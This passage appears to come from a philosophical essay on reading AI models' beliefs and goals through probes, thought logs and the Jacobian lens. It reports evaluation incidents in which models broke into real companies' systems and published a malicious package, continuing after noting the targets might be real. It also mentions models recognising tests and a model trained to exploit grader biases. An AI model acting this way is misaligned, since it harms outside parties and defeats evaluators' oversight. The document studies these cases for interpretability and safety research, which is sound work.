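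They also point out that testing a lie detector is circular, because researchers need to know what the model believes, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only test the detector on lies they can detect in some other way. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a *strong hope*, that they will support claims such as "this model doesn't believe it has goal G, with 95% probability". They consider the strong hope well beyond current methods.

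### A simulated network and a real one

Suppose two copies of an agent are told to break into a company's network and copy a hidden file. One works on a practice network and the other on a real company's network, which happens to return the same text as the practice network in response to each command. The copies compute the same activations, and both print "This network is a simulation." A perfect probe would show that both are sincere, but only the copy on the practice network is correct. Harm also depends on what is outside the machine, since a command that damages the company's records on the real network damages nothing on the practice one.

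Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text in an invented company's network. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

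- *Claude Opus 4.7* couldn't reach its invented target, which shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. At first it treated the company as the intended target. In every run, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
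- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
- *An unreleased research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It treated the machines it found as part of the exercise until it worked out that its target was real, and then it stopped.

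These incidents show how two of Chalmers's remedies can go wrong. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the internet connection, so any facts about the environment they gave a thought logger would have included the same false statement they gave the models. Descriptions would have been ambiguous in the case of Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company while trying to get at an invented one. "The company named in the task" was the invented company, and "the company whose website has this name" was the real one.

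Anthropic originally said the models held a false belief about their environment, which would make "this is a simulation" an honest mistake. It later revised this, saying that the environment gave Mythos 5 clear evidence that it was on the real internet and that the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and still attacked. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company regretted basing strong claims about Claude's beliefs only on what Claude had written about them. The new diagnosis also drew on reruns of parts of the transcripts, separate test questions and an analysis of activations.

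The real internet didn't look exactly like a practice network, so this case differs from the invented one. The dispute was about which row of the table applied, and internal evidence can help with that. It isn't settled that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. An agent might act the same way if it had no firm view on the question and the answer made little difference to what it did.

### A patient and a record

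Goals raise the same problems as beliefs, and some of their own. Suppose a hospital trains an agent to plan treatment and rewards it whenever a patient's record reads "recovered". Nurses fill in the records accurately, so throughout training patients recover exactly when their records say so. The thought log could then contain either of two entries:

- *Goal: patient 212 recovers.*
- *Goal: the record of patient 212 reads "recovered".*

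Everything the agent has done so far fits both entries. We could distinguish them with a test in which the agent has permission to edit the records. If it types "recovered" for a sick patient and cancels the treatment, the second entry looks right. But this assumes the agent doesn't take the record as proof of recovery. If it does, it might edit the record and sincerely believe the patient is well. To rule this out, we would have to check whether the agent still expects the patient to have a fever tomorrow. We therefore have to work out beliefs and goals together, as Lewis tried to do for Karl.

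Chalmers doubts that probes extend easily to goals. Researchers can label a sentence about whether Paris is in France by looking up the answer, but they can't look up whether an agent was pursuing the recovery or the record. They could train agents to have known goals, but that runs into Cooney and colleagues' circularity problem again. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with trained-in secrets and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model can likewise learn to behave as if it had a goal without having it in any further sense.

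Even if tests show that the agent is after recovery, a copy in another hospital may have a different patient 212, just as our two hospitals had different Dr Novaks. The two goals then depend on different men getting better. In a simulated ward, the goal can succeed without anyone getting better. An engineer who reads "Goal: patient 212 recovers" there would be right to feel reassured about the agent's character, but the readout doesn't mean that the agent is helping anybody.

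### Putting activations into words

Newer tools translate activations into words without a separate probe for each label. The best known is the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea is to measure what an activation generally disposes a model to say. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activations *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final layer's activations at that position and each later position *t*′. They then average the result over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

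*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*ℓ and pass the result through the step that normally turns the model's final activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the readout. Because of the averaging, a word can appear even if the model isn't about to output it in this particular text.

During some safety tests, the readouts included words such as "fake" and "fictional" although the model's output didn't mention a test, and removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour. For a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader, the readouts included "reward" and "bias". We would want this kind of evidence about the hospital's agent. "Fictional" can also appear when a model plays a character other than Claude. That might help to separate a persona's beliefs from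 the default assistant's, though it doesn't test the persona questions above.

The lens also removes one source of doubt, because it takes its words from the model's own vocabulary, whereas someone has to name an autoencoder's features. The link from a pattern to a word is therefore a fact about the network, but the link from the word to a thing is not. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in this way, the model can go on to the country's capital, currency or continent. As with "Texas", a duplicate model trained on another planet with matching texts would give the same readout.

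The average also depends on the environment. It describes what an activation leads to across prompts like those in training, and a model in a very different setting might use the same activation differently. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single unit, and that it gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

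We also can't identify a belief from a word alone. If "fake" appears while an agent reads a company's website, the agent may be treating the company, the website or the whole network as fake, or it may be thinking about fake products the company sells. Even if "fake" refers to the network, both copies of our agent would produce it, and it would be accurate only on the practice network. If a copy produced "real" while insisting in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, we would have grounds to suspect that it was insincere.

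Other tools produce whole sentences. Barez and colleagues discuss Patchscopes, which insert an activation into a new prompt and have the model describe it in words, and LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Their outputs are closer to Chalmers's log, because a sentence such as "the user is a doctor" can be true or false. But a language model generates these sentences, so they raise the same questions about reference as any model's sentences. If East's engineers trained such a tool and used it on West's network, it could print, "The model believes that Odile Marsh grew up in a lighthouse." East's engineers would take this to be about a woman West's network had never learned about. Lewis's format has a place for the context that would prevent this mistake, but someone who knows where the network comes from has to fill it in.
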